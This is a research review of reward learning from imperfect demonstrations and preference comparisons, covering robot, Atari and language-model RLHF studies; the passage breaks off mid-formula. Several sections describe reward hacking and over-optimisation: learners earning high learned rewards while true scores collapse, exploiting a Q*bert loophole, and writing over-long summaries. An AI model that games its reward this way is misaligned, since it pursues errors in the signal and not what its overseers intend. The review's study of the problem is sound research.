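In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people want an autonomous car to drive as they do. Fifteen students each drove a 9.6-mile course in a driving simulator. On a later day they returned as passengers and rated four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. To keep the students from recognising their own driving, the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out the wobbles in the steering.

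On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of four driving tasks. Most didn't realise this. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% chose the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which correlated at only 0.40 with their actual style.

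The size of the gap is uncertain. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks. On the task of changing lanes around a slow car and merging back, the students' average choice was actually more aggressive than their own driving. The statistical test also treated each student's preferences on different tasks as separate observations, which makes the overall result look stronger than 15 people can support. The simulator didn't move, and students chose from only four styles, which may not have included their ideal.

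A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), is consistent with the main finding. Most of its participants preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic. They also misjudged their own style and gave it mediocre ratings.

When people drive differently from how they want to be driven, more demonstrations would only reinforce the wrong style in a robot. The correction has to come from comparisons, which people make as passengers.

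The study by Basu and colleagues also gives a reason to be careful with iterated correction. Their students tended to prefer the driving style they thought was their own. They may have assumed that the style they liked was theirs, in which case there is no bias to worry about. But if people like a style because they think it is theirs, a demonstration they recognise would have an unfair advantage.

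### Robot studies from 2025 and 2026

Many newer systems represent the reward with a neural network instead of a weighted sum. A network can capture more complicated preferences but is harder to correct. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer a reward from demonstrations of a simulated arm pressing a button, then continued training the same network on comparisons. The arm's success rate stalled at 20%. The researchers attribute this to the abrupt change in training objective and to differences between the demonstrations and the situations the arm later encountered.

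When they left the demonstration-based reward r₀ unchanged and trained a second network to add a correction r′, the success rate reached 100%:

reward = r₀ + r′, with r′ between −1 and 1

The demonstrations were equally informative in both cases, so the stall came from how the robot used them. A scripted teacher used the true reward to answer comparisons in batches of 50, up to 5,000 in a full run. Because this is far more than in any of the DemPref experiments, the result is the best evidence from robotics that a learner can overcome the limits of a reward inferred from demonstrations.

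The cap on r′ can also create a lasting limit. If r₀ scores a wrong action 3 points above the right one, the correction can lower the wrong action's score by at most 1 and raise the right one's by at most 1, so the wrong action stays ahead no matter how many comparisons the teacher makes. To make this problem rarer, Cao and colleagues shrink any initial reward whose values are too spread out. The correction can still be large within the cap. When they started from a hand-written reward with its sign reversed, so that it rewarded the opposite of the goal, the arm still reached 100%.

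Rewards learned from demonstrations were usually worse starting points than rewards written by a person or a language model. The gap was largest when the scripted teacher made mistakes. When 10% of the teacher's answers were wrong, the arm pressed the button 99% of the time starting from a hand-written reward, 47% starting from demonstrations, and 16% with neither. Cao and colleagues think incomplete demonstrations kept the arm close to the movements it had been shown, which is another case of the coverage problem. Training stopped after a fixed number of steps, so it is unclear whether starting from demonstrations slowed the arm's learning or limited it.

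They also tried the method on a real Franka arm, but with hand-written starting rewards and computer-generated answers. In a pushing task, it succeeded 70% of the time after 600,000 training steps, compared with 50% for a preference learner without a starting reward. After 800,000 steps, the rates were 95% and 90%, so the starting reward mostly made learning faster. Even a crude starting reward helped more in a task that required picking up a block, where the method reached 95% and the learner without a starting reward never succeeded at any checkpoint.

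Merker and colleagues studied a case closer to poor human teaching. In their knife-carrying test, the arm with the ordinary prior still went too close to the neglected cat or stove after ten questions, whether the questions were chosen by information gain or at random. Choosing questions by information gain, starting from the misleading belief, therefore did not visibly improve the arm's routes.

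Two other recent studies improve the questions without using demonstrations. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, made it practical to choose questions by information gain when the reward is a neural network, by tracking uncertainty about a few combinations of the network's parameters rather than about every parameter. Their method can begin with a small set of answered comparisons, whereas DemPref begins with a demonstration. *CRED* (2026) had 25 people teach robots in tabletop and navigation tasks, with only six questions per task.

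### How long the experiments ran

Most of these studies stopped after 6 to 25 questions. That is enough to measure how fast a robot learns at first, but seldom enough to tell whether imperfect demonstrations delay learning or permanently limit it.

If a poor demonstration puts a robot 0.30 behind on the cosine score and the gap halves every 20 questions, the gap is 0.13 after 25 questions and 0.01 after 100. If instead 0.10 of the gap is permanent and the rest halves every 8.5 questions, the gap is also 0.13 after 25 questions, but it is still 0.10 after 100. The gaps in the two cases never differ by more than about 0.025 during the first 25 questions, and eight runs would probably be too few to detect such a small difference.

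A longer study with people looks feasible. In one of Cao and colleagues' experiments, five volunteers compared movements of a simulated arm opening a window, with a limit of 400 questions. A study of that length could give some robots a good demonstration and others a poor one, then track how the gap in their performance changes.

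## Experiments in video games and simulated movement

Video games and simulated robots allow longer tests than physical robots do. A program with access to the true score can answer thousands of comparisons in place of a person, and the same score measures the learner's final performance. In some of these experiments, the harm from poor demonstrations fades as the learner receives more comparisons, while in others it persists, mostly because of how the training program uses the demonstrations.

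### How the Atari learner used demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues ran the earliest direct test with deep neural networks. They trained a learner on nine Atari games, with recordings of an expert game tester as the demonstrations. Training had four steps:

1. The policy learned to imitate the demonstrations and then played the game.
2. A judge compared 500 pairs of clips from that play, and the team fitted a reward model to the answers.
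3. The policy trained on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
4. The policy played for 100,000 steps and learned from the reward model's scores. The judge then compared some new clips, and the reward model trained on the enlarged set of answers. This step ran 500 times.

A full run took 50 million steps and 6,800 comparisons. Other runs used 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 comparisons.

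The program permanently kept the demonstrations in the learner's memory of past steps. Flawed demonstrations shouldn't do much harm there, because the program rescored every stored step with the latest reward model. If the comparisons showed that a move was bad, the learner then learned from the stored copy to avoid that move.

Training also used an extra loss that favoured the demonstrator's actions. The learner estimates the total reward that will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose that in a racing game it estimates 5.2 for accelerating and 5.0 for braking, but the demonstrator braked. The extra loss penalises the learner until its estimate for braking exceeds its estimate for accelerating by at least 1.

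### Where demonstrations helped and where they hurt

The table compares the demonstrator's scores with the learner's after a program with access to the true score had answered 6,800 comparisons. The scores with demonstrations come from runs that also used automatic labels, which ranked the demonstrator's clips above the learner's first attempts.

| Game | Demonstrator's average | Demonstrator's best | Learner with demonstrations | Learner without demonstrations |
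|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 19,844 | 4,100 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 38 | 79 | 85 | 100 |
| Enduro | 641 | 803 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 99,320 | 35,000 | – |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 34,900 | 3,000 | no progress |
| Pong | −8 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 74,456 | 52,000 | no progress |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 99,450 | 14,000 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 101,120 | 500 | 1,000 |

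Demonstrations helped by giving the learner better coverage of the game. They were essential in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. In Q*bert, a learner with demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

The learner passed the demonstrator's best score only in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, the three games with weak demonstrations. Its low scores in the other games aren't evidence that demonstrations held it back. In Beamrider and Q*bert it did even worse without them, so the main weakness there was in the learner. In Seaquest, the team had removed the game-over signal, and the learner never learned to surface its submarine for air, with or without demonstrations.

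Enduro, a racing game, comes closest to showing a lasting limit. Without demonstrations, the score rose from 1,400 with 3,400 comparisons to 1,600 with 6,800. Extra comparisons didn't raise the score when the learner also had demonstrations, so the gap widened. That learner still drove far better than the demonstrator.

The likely cause is the extra loss, which doesn't weaken as comparisons are added. When Ibarz and colleagues phased it out during training, the Enduro score improved, but scores fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the learner needed the demonstrations. Overall, the change brought no significant gain. The loss doesn't impose a fixed limit on performance, since a learner that kept it but trained on the game's true score reached 1,930 in Enduro.

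Automatic labels caused a different problem in Breakout. The best strategy is to tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it, which the demonstrator never did. The labels raised scores in the three games that need the most exploration but lowered them in Breakout, although scores there varied a lot between runs. One would expect later comparisons to outweigh the automatic labels, which are added only at the start. The experiment couldn't test this, because the shorter schedules cut both the automatic labels and the judge's answers, always leaving about one label for every seven answers.

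### Learning from a ranking of poor demonstrations

A learner can get more from poor demonstrations if someone ranks them. Suppose three recordings show a simulated robot walking one, two and three metres before it falls. A learner that only imitates them will walk about that far. A learner that is also given the ranking can infer that distance is good, and a reward that rises with distance will score a ten-metre walk higher than any of the recordings.

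Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, built a program called T-REX. For each Atari game, it received 12 recordings of a partly trained game-playing program, ranked by their true scores. T-REX cut the recordings into short clips and used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward network that gave higher rewards to clips from better recordings. It then trained a new policy on that reward, without further feedback.

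Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need to supply a ranking. Their program, D-REX, learns to imitate the demonstrations, then plays games with some of its actions replaced by random ones (between 2% and 100% in the Atari tests). It ranks games with less randomness higher, on the assumption that they show better play, and passes the ranked games to T-REX.

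| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

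T-REX outperformed its best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX did so in six of seven games and in both of its simulated movement tasks. These results are somewhat flattering because each score is the average from the best of three training runs. The demonstrations were also very weak. In Enduro, T-REX scored seven times as much as its best demonstration but still fell short of the human tester's average of 641.

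The quality of the demonstrations still mattered. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged simulated robot runs forward, the best demonstrations in three sets covered distances of 13, 45 and 90. T-REX reached 47, 62 and 143 respectively, while training on the true reward reached 199. With the worst set, T-REX learned to crawl faster than the robot in the demonstrations instead of learning to run.

More comparisons of the same recordings wouldn't have helped much. Twelve recordings form only 66 pairs, and once someone has ranked them all correctly, further comparisons add no information. Any fixed set of demonstrations has this limit, and getting past it requires comparing new behaviour.

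### When the trend continues beyond the demonstrations

A learner can pass its demonstrator this way only if the learned reward keeps rising with the true reward in situations that no demonstration reached. Brown, Goo and Niekum proved that the learner is certain to do better than the demonstrator's average if

best possible reward − demonstrator's average reward > d + 2ε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is the largest error in the learned reward in any situation, demonstrated or not. The discount γ multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay, and d measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the best behaviour. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the last term is 2 points. If d is ignored, the learner is then guaranteed to beat a demonstrator who averages 90 out of a possible 100, but not one who averages 99. Poor demonstrators are easier to beat, provided their demonstrations still show what they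 were trying to do.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. T-REX's reward for Q*bert followed the true score poorly outside the recordings, but the learner happened to find a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that earned thousands of points. D-REX also exploited a known loophole in Q*bert, so these scores are weak evidence that either program learned the goal.

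The trend also failed to hold in other tests. In Pong, T-REX learned to favor long games that neither side clearly won. In Hero, which involves finding a way through a maze while pursuing several objectives, it scored zero. With Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it covered a distance of 7 after being trained on a recording that covered 55.

D-REX has another weakness when demonstrators share a habit. If every recorded driver keeps to the slow lane, the policy trained to imitate them does too, and adding random actions makes it stray from that lane. D-REX would then rank the slow lane as better, no matter how many noisy games it generated. A judge could correct this by comparing driving in the two lanes.

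Both programs also fix the reward before training the final policy, so nobody can correct it during that training. Ibarz and colleagues tested this risk by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new learners on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new learners earned high learned rewards while their true scores collapsed. When comparisons continued during training, the judge could mark such behaviour as bad soon after it appeared, and the team saw no persistent exploitation.

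### Correcting poor demonstrations with comparisons

*Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Cao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes PAIL, a program that combines ranking demonstrations with trying new behaviour. It starts with ten imperfect demonstrations, and a judge compares segments of them. PAIL then imitates the demonstrations, weighting each in proportion to exp(r/β), where r is its learned reward and β controls how much more weight the best ones get. With β at 50, demonstrations with rewards of 0, 50 and 100 get 9%, 24% and 67% of the weight. Every 100,000 steps, PAIL adds three of its promising recent attempts to the collection, and the judge makes more comparisons.

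In one test, a simulated walking robot trained with the weights alone improved until it roughly matched the best original demonstration. It surpassed that demonstration only when PAIL also added new attempts.

With 60 comparisons, answered by a script using the true reward, PAIL outperformed the best demonstration in 16 of 18 combinations of movement task and demonstration quality. Across five tasks, it averaged 0.75 from the worst demonstrations and 0.94 from the best, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best result of ordinary reinforcement learning. After 1,400 comparisons, the averages were 0.78 and 0.92, so training from the worst demonstrations had only partly caught up. Most of this narrowing came from one task with erratic scores. Across the other four, the gap stayed at about 0.13.

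Giving the learners with a poor start 23 times as many comparisons hardly helped them. This may be due to limited training time rather than a lasting limit. Every run stopped after a million steps, and PAIL can improve its collection by only three attempts at a time. In the one task where the researchers varied the number of comparisons more finely, 20 were enough for performance to level off.

*Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences*, a paper from 2023, gives clearer evidence of a delay. 

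*Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (AILP) trains a network to tell the demonstrations from the learner's attempts and rewards the learner for attempts that resemble the demonstrations. It adds a penalty whenever the network's scores for two attempts contradict the judge's preference.

The researchers tested AILP on simulated robot arms, using demonstrations either from experts or from partly trained policies that usually failed the task. For the window-opening task, they varied the number of demonstrations and the number of comparisons. The table shows success rates. Results with demonstrations are averaged over runs that used one to nine of them.

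| Comparisons per 5,000 steps | No demonstrations | Imperfect demonstrations | Expert demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 24% | 77% |
| 1 | 8% | 81% | 82% |
| 5 | 65% | 85% | 91% |
| 10 | 72% | 96% | 97% |
| 15 | 78% | 97% | 95% |
| 20 | 98% | 96% | 92% |

Without comparisons, the learner scored 53 points lower with poor demonstrations than with better ones. One comparison every 5,000 steps almost closed the gap, and later differences were small and didn't consistently favor either set of demonstrations. Poor demonstrations were also far better than none when comparisons were scarce. But a success rate can't exceed 100%, so it may not reflect differences in how smoothly or quickly the arm opened the window.

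In a harder task, pulling a lever, the expert succeeded only 22% of the time. AILP did better than that on average but stayed below 50%, and its results varied widely.

AILP may not work as well elsewhere. When Cao, Luo and colleagues tested their own implementation on the five movement tasks, it averaged only 0.28 after 1,400 comparisons, below the average demonstration. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that this may be because AILP's two training signals conflict.

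### Human judges and human demonstrations

Most of the results so far depend on simulated judges. Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to compare clips. The contractors made about 750 comparisons an hour, so a full run took roughly nine hours. Their answers worked about as well as the simulated judge's in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

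Between 5% and 10% of the contractors' answers were mistakes, which did little harm except in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also judged play differently from the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized deaths, which the score does not, and the learner became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. More comparisons of this kind would give the learner a more certain estimate of the contractors' goal. That may not be a failure if the aim is to do what the judge wants.

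To test human rankings, Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare the 12 recordings for each game. The workers agreed with the true scores on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still outscored the best recording in five of eight games. In Enduro, where the workers were least accurate, T-REX's score fell from 587 to almost zero.

In a separate test, T-REX learned from recordings of human novices, ranked by their true scores. It raised the best score from 875 to 6,869 in Q*bert, from 470 to 1,092 in Space Invaders and from 4,210 to about 20,000 in Video Pinball. It did worse than the novices in Ms Pacman and scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. A policy can therefore learn from people's clumsy play and still play better than they did. However, this test used perfect rankings, while the test with human rankings used recordings of a program playing.

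In their contractor runs, Ibarz and colleagues combined human demonstrations with human comparisons. However, they ran each condition only once and didn't include a learner with human comparisons but no demonstrations, so the runs can't show how much of any shortfall the demonstrations caused.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) describes LEOPARD, a method that trains one reward model on comparisons and demonstrations together. With limited feedback, LEOPARD did better than AILP and better than learning a reward from demonstrations first and then refining it with comparisons. A program supplied all the feedback in these experiments.

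LEOPARD ranks a positive demonstration above every attempt the learner makes, including later ones. This was reasonable in the tests because the demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward. If a demonstration were poor, the learner would eventually do better, and each attempt after that would add a false ranking. The judge compares only the learner's own attempts, so its answers would never directly contradict those rankings. The false rankings could put a lasting limit on what the judge's feedback can teach. The Atari system avoids this because its automatic labels cover only the learner's first attempts. LEOPARD does let a teacher mark a demonstration as a bad example, which would help if the teacher recognised the problem.

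Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) take almost the opposite approach in *Imitating the Imperfect* and assume that most of the data may be bad. Their program, LEOS-IL, learns from several demonstrators of unknown skill by predicting which of them produced each action. Suppose one demonstrator acts well 5% of the time and another 15%. If both supply the same amount of data, a good action is three times as likely to come from the second, while a bad one is slightly more likely to come from the first. These patterns separate the actions into two groups but don't show which group is good. A single answer from an expert can identify the good group.

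In simulated movement tasks where every demonstrator acted well only 5% to 15% of the time, LEOS-IL performed about as well as methods trained only on the good actions. The method assumes that the demonstrators mix the same good policy with the same bad one. It therefore needs good actions somewhere in the data, and it cannot detect a mistake that every demonstrator makes all the time.

A demonstration can also be good in some parts and bad in others. PAIL gives each recording a single weight, so it can't keep only the good parts. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), which studies robot imitation, uses retries within a recording to identify the segments that contain mistakes and gives those segments less weight.

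People can also correct a learner while it acts. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) turns each expert takeover into preference labels for the situations the learner was about to reach. In simulation, this meant the expert had to give fewer demonstrations. But the method assumes that the expert's correction is always the best action, so a clumsy correction would produce misleading labels, as a clumsy demonstration did in Breakout.

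## Language models trained on human preferences after imitation

In the best-known language-model experiments, people wrote the examples and people also judged the later answers. These experiments resemble the robot-arm study more closely than most of the game experiments do, because a program usually made the comparisons in the games. Preference training made the models better than their examples, so imperfect demonstrations did not set an upper limit on performance. But none of the early experiments repeated the training with better or worse examples, so they don't show how much the imperfections hurt the final models.

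### Results against the human examples

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The demonstrations were the posters' own summaries of about 123,000 posts. After the imitation stage, the team fitted a reward model to about 65,000 human comparisons and trained the policy against it with a KL penalty.

Judges preferred the imitation model's summaries to the human-written ones 43% of the time, and those of a preference-trained model a tenth the size 61% of the time. A larger preference-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, wrote longer summaries, but judges still preferred them to the human-written ones about 65% of the time after the researchers corrected for length. Judges gave that model's summaries a perfect score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written summaries and 20% for those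 of an imitation-only model of the same size.

The demonstrations were weak because Reddit users write summaries casually, and the preference-trained models clearly surpassed them. However, the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and Stiennon and colleagues could not collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra effort rather than from the use of comparisons.

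For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues compared the preference-trained model with the imitation-only model, not with the contractors' own answers. Contractors preferred the preference-trained model's answers 73.4% of the time, an advantage of about one point in the Bradley-Terry formula. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. Imitating more examples did not have the same effect. Two versions of the model, each fine-tuned on about a million examples from a public collection, won only 26.8% and 29.8% of the time against the imitation-only model. However, those collections focus on tasks that are easy to score automatically, while most of InstructGPT's users wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

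*Llama 2* (2023) describes a chatbot that Meta trained on 27,540 example answers and more than 1.4 million comparisons. The team checked 180 examples by hand and found that the imitation model's answers were often as good as the annotators', and it shifted its effort from writing answers to comparing them. Human judges preferred the finished 70-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's ChatGPT on 36% of about 4,000 prompts and rated the two equal on another 31.5%. This result doesn't isolate the effect of preference training because the comparison was with another company's chatbot.

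### Writing skill as a limit

Meta's researchers describe a model trained only by imitation as "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". They argue that during preference training the model can find "writing trajectories that even the best annotators may not chart", and that people can judge such answers even if they couldn't write them. They offer this as an explanation of their results but did not test it separately.

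Meta's training method shows how a model could outperform its annotators. For each prompt, the model wrote several answers, the reward model picked the best one, and the team trained the model to imitate it. Suppose the quality of the model's answers follows a normal distribution and the reward model makes no mistakes. The best of 10 answers is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 is about 2.5 above. If the annotators' own answers have the same average and spread, the best of 100 beats more than 99% of them. Training on the best answers raises the model's average, so the next round starts from a higher one.

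*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that a model that solves 10% of maths problems after imitation could reach 80% with reinforcement learning, so a model's score after imitation is not the most it can achieve. Some writers still describe imitation as a ceiling, and the guide gives the reason that a model that never answers a problem correctly receives no reward to learn from. This argument is weaker for human comparisons, because a person can say which of two wrong answers is closer to being right.

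### Loss of variety

A model that gives nearly the same answer every time leaves people little to choose between. To measure how much answers varied, Meta's team gave successive versions of its chatbot 10 creative prompts and 10 factual ones. Each version answered every prompt 25 times at each of several temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. On creative prompts, the preference-trained versions stayed about as varied as the imitation model. On factual prompts, they increasingly repeated one answer, even at high temperatures.

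The measure counts shared sequences of words, so it misses answers that make the same point in different words. The sample of 20 prompts is also small. Repetition is harmless if the repeated answer is right, but if it is wrong, annotators seldom see an alternative, so more comparisons can do little to correct it.

A higher temperature recovers some variety. Raising it from 1 to 1.3, for example, increases a 10% chance of picking the less likely of two words to about 16%. Temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 worked best for finding a high-scoring answer among 10 to 100 attempts by the preference-trained model. Meta also took the two answers in each pair from different versions of the model and varied their temperatures to give annotators more varied pairs.

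A model can also lose skills when it is trained only on its own recent answers. Meta trained the third version of its model only on answers from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem. The imitation stage can narrow a model in a similar way. *PriFT* (2026) found that models trained with an imitation method that seemed to favour fewer lines of reasoning gained less from later training with checkable answers.

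### Whose answers people compare

When annotators compare only the imitation model's own answers, they can reward the better ones but rarely see answers unlike those it usually gives. A fixed public dataset adds variety because it contains answers from other models. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* measured how much these answers differ from the imitation model's own.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that, on 2,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, the starting models gave their own answers a higher probability than the dataset's in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons. Judgments of the dataset's answers can therefore identify better answers than the model usually writes, but they provide less information about the mistakes the model makes.

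Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can use answers from any source, but *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward. Suppose the reference policy gives a preferred answer and a rejected one 1% of the time each. If training cuts the preferred answer to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.1%, the loss falls because the preferred answer is now five times as likely as the rejected one, even though it is half as likely as before.

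DPO on fixed data also seems to depend heavily on the imitation stage. In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and another language model judged the summaries. DPO scored 0.16 out of 1 for success without a prior imitation stage and 0.99 with one. Similarly, *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that DPO on fixed data alone often failed to beat imitation in larger models such as Llama-3.1-8B. These results show that demonstrations help, but not what happens when the demonstrations are poor.

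Feedback on a model's fresh answers addresses its current mistakes. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies suggesting that training on fresh answers often works better than training on a fixed set. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) reports a test on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 that separates the effect of fresh answers from the effect of good ones. DPO with newly generated images beat DPO with a fixed dataset on all five automatic measures. Its win rates against the original model were between 3 and 19 percentage points higher, for example 77.4% compared with 73.3%. Yet the new images were generally worse than the preferred images in the dataset, and training the model to imitate them worked much less well than training it to imitate those preferred images. Comparisons of mediocre images from the current model were therefore more useful than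 comparisons of better images from the dataset.

That result may not carry over to text, but the evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. In tests on summaries, Song and colleagues' hybrid method beat ordinary DPO by applying the KL penalty to fresh answers, without any new judgments. Kim and colleagues also proved that no learner restricted to the starting policy's answers can avoid the long delay they found for fixed data.

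The drawback is the cost of new judgments. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which developers generate one batch of answers from the current model before training and mix it with existing data. Meta instead collected new comparisons every week because its reward models quickly lost accuracy when the chatbot's answers changed.

### Errors far from the imitation model

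A reward model learns from a limited range of answers. If longer answers are usually better within that range, the model may learn to reward length itself, and a policy trained against it will keep writing longer answers after people have stopped liking them. Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early reward model, using weaker KL penalties to let some move farther from the imitation model. As the policies moved farther, human judges liked their summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Even their later reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model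 scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more precisely by replacing the human judge with a large reward model. This judge labelled 100,000 comparisons of answers from imitation-trained models. The team used most of them to train smaller reward models, optimised policies against those, and then scored the policies with the judge. With d as the square root of the KL distance from the imitation policy, the true gain from reinforcement learning followed

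gain = d × (α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. For example, if α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the gain peaks at 0.82 when the KL distance is 7.4, then falls to 0.50 at about 30 and to zero at about 55. Beyond that, the policy is worse than the imitation model it started from.

The team also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The true score rose and fell in a similar way, with gain = d × (α − βd). Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the true score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were little better than chance.

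More recent work finds the same problem with other training methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained with DPO also depart from people's intentions when they move far from their reference policy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a method that rewards a policy for keeping its answers varied instead of keeping them close to a reference. The 2.8-billion-parameter model in Pythia, a family of open language models, over-optimised severely. The 1-billion and 6.9-billion models moved a similar distance from the reference without immediately collapsing, so developers could not have used one size to predict a safe distance for another. Training with a well-tuned KL penalty was stable.

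This is a reason to stay near the answers that people have judged, which may differ from the original demonstrations. For InstructGPT, staying near one largely meant staying near the other, because most of the judged answers came from models trained to imitate demonstrations. New comparisons of the policy's answers extend the reward model's range to those answers, so the policy can move away from the demonstrations while staying near answers that people have judged.

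Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of fresh comparisons. Splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model in each, should add β × d × log k to the true gain. In the example above, at a KL distance of about 30, two rounds would raise the gain from 0.50 to about 1.6, and four rounds to about 2.8. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The estimate assumes α and β stay the same in every round, which the team did not test. The 2026 survey describes later work that found diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

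Gao and colleagues started all their policies from the same kind of demonstrations and used a model in place of human judges. Such models also make errors. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) matched human choices 75.2% of the time.

### Demonstrations as a target score

Demonstrations can also prevent over-optimisation without a KL penalty. Rita and colleagues gave the reward model a human example for each prompt and trained the policy to match its score:

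new reward = −(score of the policy's answer − score of the demonstration)²

The policy can write something quite different from the demonstration, but it gains no reward by scoring higher. Demonstrations in the summarisation task scored 4.14 on average. Against a demonstration with that score, an answer that scores 5.64 receives a reward of −2.25, the same as an answer that scores 2.64.

Matching the demonstrations' reward scores helped when the reward model was easy to exploit. In one test, a policy was trained to write positive film reviews, with rewards from a program that detects positive sentiment. Without any penalty, the policy received near-perfect rewards, but the judge rated its text as almost completely unnatural. A KL penalty prevented this, but the team had to try several strengths to find a good one. Matching the demonstrations' scores produced text about as natural as imitation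 did, and more often resulted in a positive review.

The summarisation results are less favourable to the method. A language-model judge scored success and naturalness in the table from 0 to 1.

| Training | Reward model's score | Length in tokens | Success | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the demonstrations themselves) | 4.14 | 40 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Imitation only | 0.03 | 44 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
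| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Reinforcement learning, tuned KL penalty | 3.92 | 136 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Matching the demonstrations' score | 4.17 | 138 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Matching their score and length | 4.23 | 39 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Training without a penalty did no visible harm, which Rita and colleagues attribute to a good reward model. The protected policies scored about 1.5 points lower on the learned reward with no measurable benefit, although the judge's scores were too close to the maximum to show whether those points reflected better summaries. The policy trained to match only the score also wrote summaries more than three times as long as the demonstrations, until the team added length as a second target.

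Under this method, poor demonstrations would place a lasting limit on the policy. More comparisons would make the reward model more accurate, but training would still push the policy toward the demonstrator's score and reduce its reward for exceeding that score. Rita and colleagues suggest that annotators could mark especially good answers to serve as demonstrations, or that a stronger model could write the demonstrations, and either change would raise the target score.

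Another approach adds imitation to the usual preference objective. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version of DPO that also trains the policy to imitate samples from the starting model, to reduce over-optimisation. This pulls the policy back towards the starting model's behaviour, including its flaws, but doesn't directly penalise a high reward as a target score does.

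### How far a policy should move

A policy that stays too close to the imitation model misses better answers, and one that moves too far exploits errors in the reward model. The right distance depends on how much preference feedback the reward model has received. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the possible gain:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

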